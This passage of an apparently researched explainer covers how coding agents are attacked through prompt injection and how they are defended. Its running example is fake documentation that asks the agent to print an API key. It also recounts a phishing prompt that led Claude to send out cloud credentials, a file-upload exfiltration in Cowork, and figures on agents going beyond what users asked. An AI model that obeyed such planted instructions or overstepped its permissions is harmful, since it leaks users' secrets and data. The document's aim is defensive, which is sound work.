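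Software can also look for differences between the text a page displays and the text a model would extract from it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes a detector called PhantomLint that does this for PDFs and HTML. The same comparison could expose a malicious font, which displays different letters from those in the file.

Zychlinski suggests removing hidden elements and stripping HTML tags before the model reads a page. The hidden elements must be removed first, because the software needs the page's styling to identify them. The alternative is to keep the markup. Models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests obeyed fewer injections when they received it, but it uses many more tokens. Neither approach helps if the server puts the injected instruction in an ordinary visible paragraph and sends it only to agents.

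### Training the model to resist

Training models to resist injections needs no setup by the user. Recent models resist most injections, though an attacker who tries repeatedly is still more likely to succeed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence bypassed twelve recent defences. One of these was spotlighting, which marks fetched text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.

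Training also doesn't help much when the hostile text arrives as the user's own message, as it does with "Summarize with AI" links. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran a phishing exercise that sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

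Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped this, because a classifier that relies on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect.

### A reader without tools

Another approach is to accept that a page may fool the model that reads it, and to give that model no way to do damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one version, the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model has tools but never reads untrusted text. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to read that text.

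CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, develops this idea further. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it works in three steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no web pages, and writes a short program that fixes which tools to use and how data moves between them.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, the software calls the reading model, which returns a value such as a date or an address.
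3. The software tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy.

For the fake documentation, the plan might be to fetch the page, extract the API's address and parameters, and write the code. No step prints an environment variable, and the reader's output can't add a step that does. The request for the key therefore has no effect, even if it completely misleads the reader.

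The reader can still pass on false facts. If the planner asks for the address where the new code should send its requests, the reader might return one that belongs to the attacker. The software can check that the answer is a valid web address, but not that it is the right one. The developer might then run the finished code with a real key, which would send the key to the attacker.

Tags limit this problem but don't solve it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through an example in which an agent sends an email to an address that the reader took from an untrusted message. Injected text can't change the subject or body, and the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted, so a policy could stop the agent from sending anything private there. When the user wants a summary, everything useful comes from the untrusted page, so a tag can serve as a warning but can't show which parts are false.

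Fixing the plan first also makes the agent less flexible. Developers often want an agent to learn its next steps from the documentation, and a planner that hasn't read the documentation can't know those steps. Someone may have to write a policy for each task. The separation also fails if another part of the system trusts the reader's output too much. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one agent passes on database content that contains an injection, and a second agent receives it as part of its user's request.

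*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's proposed actions with those of an isolated planner. The paper reports no successful attacks on a benchmark called InjecAgent, and very few false alarms. These results are encouraging, but like Trajectory Labs' zero, they cover only the attacks in the test. The design is a better argument than the test results, because a model without tools can't run a command, however thoroughly a page has misled it.

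Claude Code's separate page reader gives only part of this protection, because the main model receives the page reader's answer as ordinary text and can change its plans in response.

### Keeping keys out of reach

The simplest way to protect a key is to start the agent without it. If the environment variable doesn't exist in the agent's session, the command in the fake documentation prints an empty line. But the agent then can't do work that needs the key, such as testing its code against the real API.

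A credential proxy lets the agent use a key without seeing it. In the setup that Anthropic recommends, the agent sends its request to a proxy outside its environment, which adds the key and forwards the request. The proxy can also refuse any destination that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic does something similar with GitHub tokens in its cloud sessions.

A proxy that adds keys to an agent's requests takes some work to set up. Most requests are encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt them first, and the agent's machine has to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings.

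Claude Code has a built-in version, which Anthropic calls masking. Commands receive a placeholder instead of the key, and a proxy swaps in the real value only on requests to hosts the developer has chosen. An agent that obeyed the fake documentation would send the attacker a worthless placeholder. The developer has to turn masking on and list every credential it should cover. Masking applies only to commands that run in Claude Code's sandbox, and by default even those commands can read credential files.

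A proxy keeps the key away from the agent, but a hijacked agent could still send harmful requests through the proxy, for example to delete records. The key should therefore have as few permissions as the task allows. The case for these defences doesn't depend on measured success rates, because an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. They fail when the setup is incomplete, for example if a project file contains a second copy of the key.

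### Controlling where data can go

A sandbox restricts what a program can do on the computer, and the operating system enforces the restrictions. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. These restrictions apply regardless of what the model has read or decided.

The sandbox can also save time. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the sandbox can run without approval. But builds and tests may fail until the developer allows the hosts they need.

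Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without the sandbox, though it can be set not to start in that case. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file and web tools run outside it.

To restrict those tools too, a developer can run the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. The University of Cambridge's guide for its developers explains that containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a small virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape from. This stronger isolation does little to prevent the theft of a key if the network is open. Anthropic warns that any setup with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

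A list of allowed destinations may not protect the key from the fake documentation site, because the agent may need permission to visit that site to read it. In Claude Code, a rule that lets the web fetch tool visit a domain also lets sandboxed commands connect to it. A developer who chose to always allow the documentation site would therefore have let sandboxed commands send the key there.

Data can also reach an attacker through a legitimate service on the allowlist. An outside researcher reported such a case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Instructions in a malicious file led Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to accept only the session's own credentials, and the company now treats each entry on such a list as permission to use everything that domain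 offers.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks many of the ways data could leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business and institutional plans in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

As of December 2026, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages when its Lockdown Mode setting is on, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. The setting also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services and any app actions that conflict with its protections. On workspaces run by an organisation, administrators decide which apps stay available.

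The setting makes ChatGPT less useful, and search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI doesn't give a success rate for it and says it can't guarantee that no data will leak. A stored page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection, which may make an answer wrong.

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so it wouldn't protect a developer whose coding agent had read the fake documentation. Codex has its own settings for limiting which domains the agent can reach and which kinds of request it can make.

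### Who should approve the agent's actions?

An approval step can stop an agent that has decided to reveal a key before it does so. Claude Code originally asked the user before most risky actions. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews those actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and recent versions of Claude Code use it by default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

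Anthropic's main argument was that people approve almost everything. Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

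| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains part of their failure to refuse, but not most of it.

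The study probably makes human review look worse than it would be on important work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had no code or keys of their own to lose. The study also measured whether people notice a dangerous command, not whether they recognise the effects of a hostile page. Still, a request to print an environment variable looks less alarming than a clearly dangerous command, so there is little reason to expect people to do much better with the fake documentation.

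Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The sessions weren't randomly assigned, so differences in users or tasks could explain some of the gap.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the pages the agent has read, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Anthropic gives the example of a file with an instruction to send the project's secrets to a website "for validation". The classifier can block the transfer without seeing the file, because the user never asked for it.

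In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later helped Anthropic find weaknesses, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

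Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic's documentation supports combining the classifier with isolation. It says the classifier checks individual actions and is "not an isolation boundary", and elsewhere that it is no substitute for a sandbox. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* says that, by Rehberger's account, Anthropic treated the classifier as best effort when he reported his successful attack. Anthropic doesn't require isolation for auto mode, but recommends it as an extra layer when nobody is watching the agent. Isolation and network controls set the firm limits, and the classifier reduces how often an agent tries to exceed them.

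### The fake documentation against each defence

Apart from Zychlinski's result for the three 2025 models, the entries in this table follow from how each defence works, not from tests of this page.

| Defence | Link it targets | Likely result with the fake documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the fetched text | Reading | May miss the request, because it resembles a normal setup step |
| Looking for hidden text | Reading | Finds nothing if the request is in plain view in the agent's copy |
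| Model training | Obeying | All three 2025 models gave up the key; newer ones may refuse |
| Reader without tools, with a fixed plan | Obeying | The agent doesn't print the key, but may write code using a false address |
| No key in the agent's environment | Reach | The command prints nothing useful |
| Credential proxy or masking | Reach | The site gets no key, or a worthless placeholder |
| Sandbox with allowed destinations | Leaving | Blocks a command from sending the key, unless the site is on the list |
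| Lockdown Mode | Leaving | Blocks live web requests in ChatGPT, but does nothing in Codex |
| Human approval | Obeying and leaving | Works only if the developer notices what the command does |
| Auto mode | Obeying and leaving | Has rules against printing live keys and sending secrets out, but can miss cases |

For a coding agent that has to read unfamiliar documentation, the most useful combination is probably a session without real keys and a short list of allowed destinations. If the work needs a key, a proxy can supply it. Model training and auto mode are still worth having because they can prevent other damage, such as deleted files.

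### If you only want a summary

Someone who just wants to know what a page says doesn't need most of these defences, because an agent can summarise the page without access to a computer.

1. Use a chatbot with no access to your files, keys or command line, and disconnect email and other accounts. In ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode turns off many of these connections.
2. If you have already opened the page, paste in the text or upload a screenshot, so that the chatbot works from your copy.
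3. Treat any request in the page or the summary as a warning. A summary doesn't require you to log in, provide a key, install something or run a command. Don't switch to a coding agent to complete the step.
4. Check important facts against another source.
5. Read the summary before you paste it into a coding agent, which may treat everything in your message as your own instructions.
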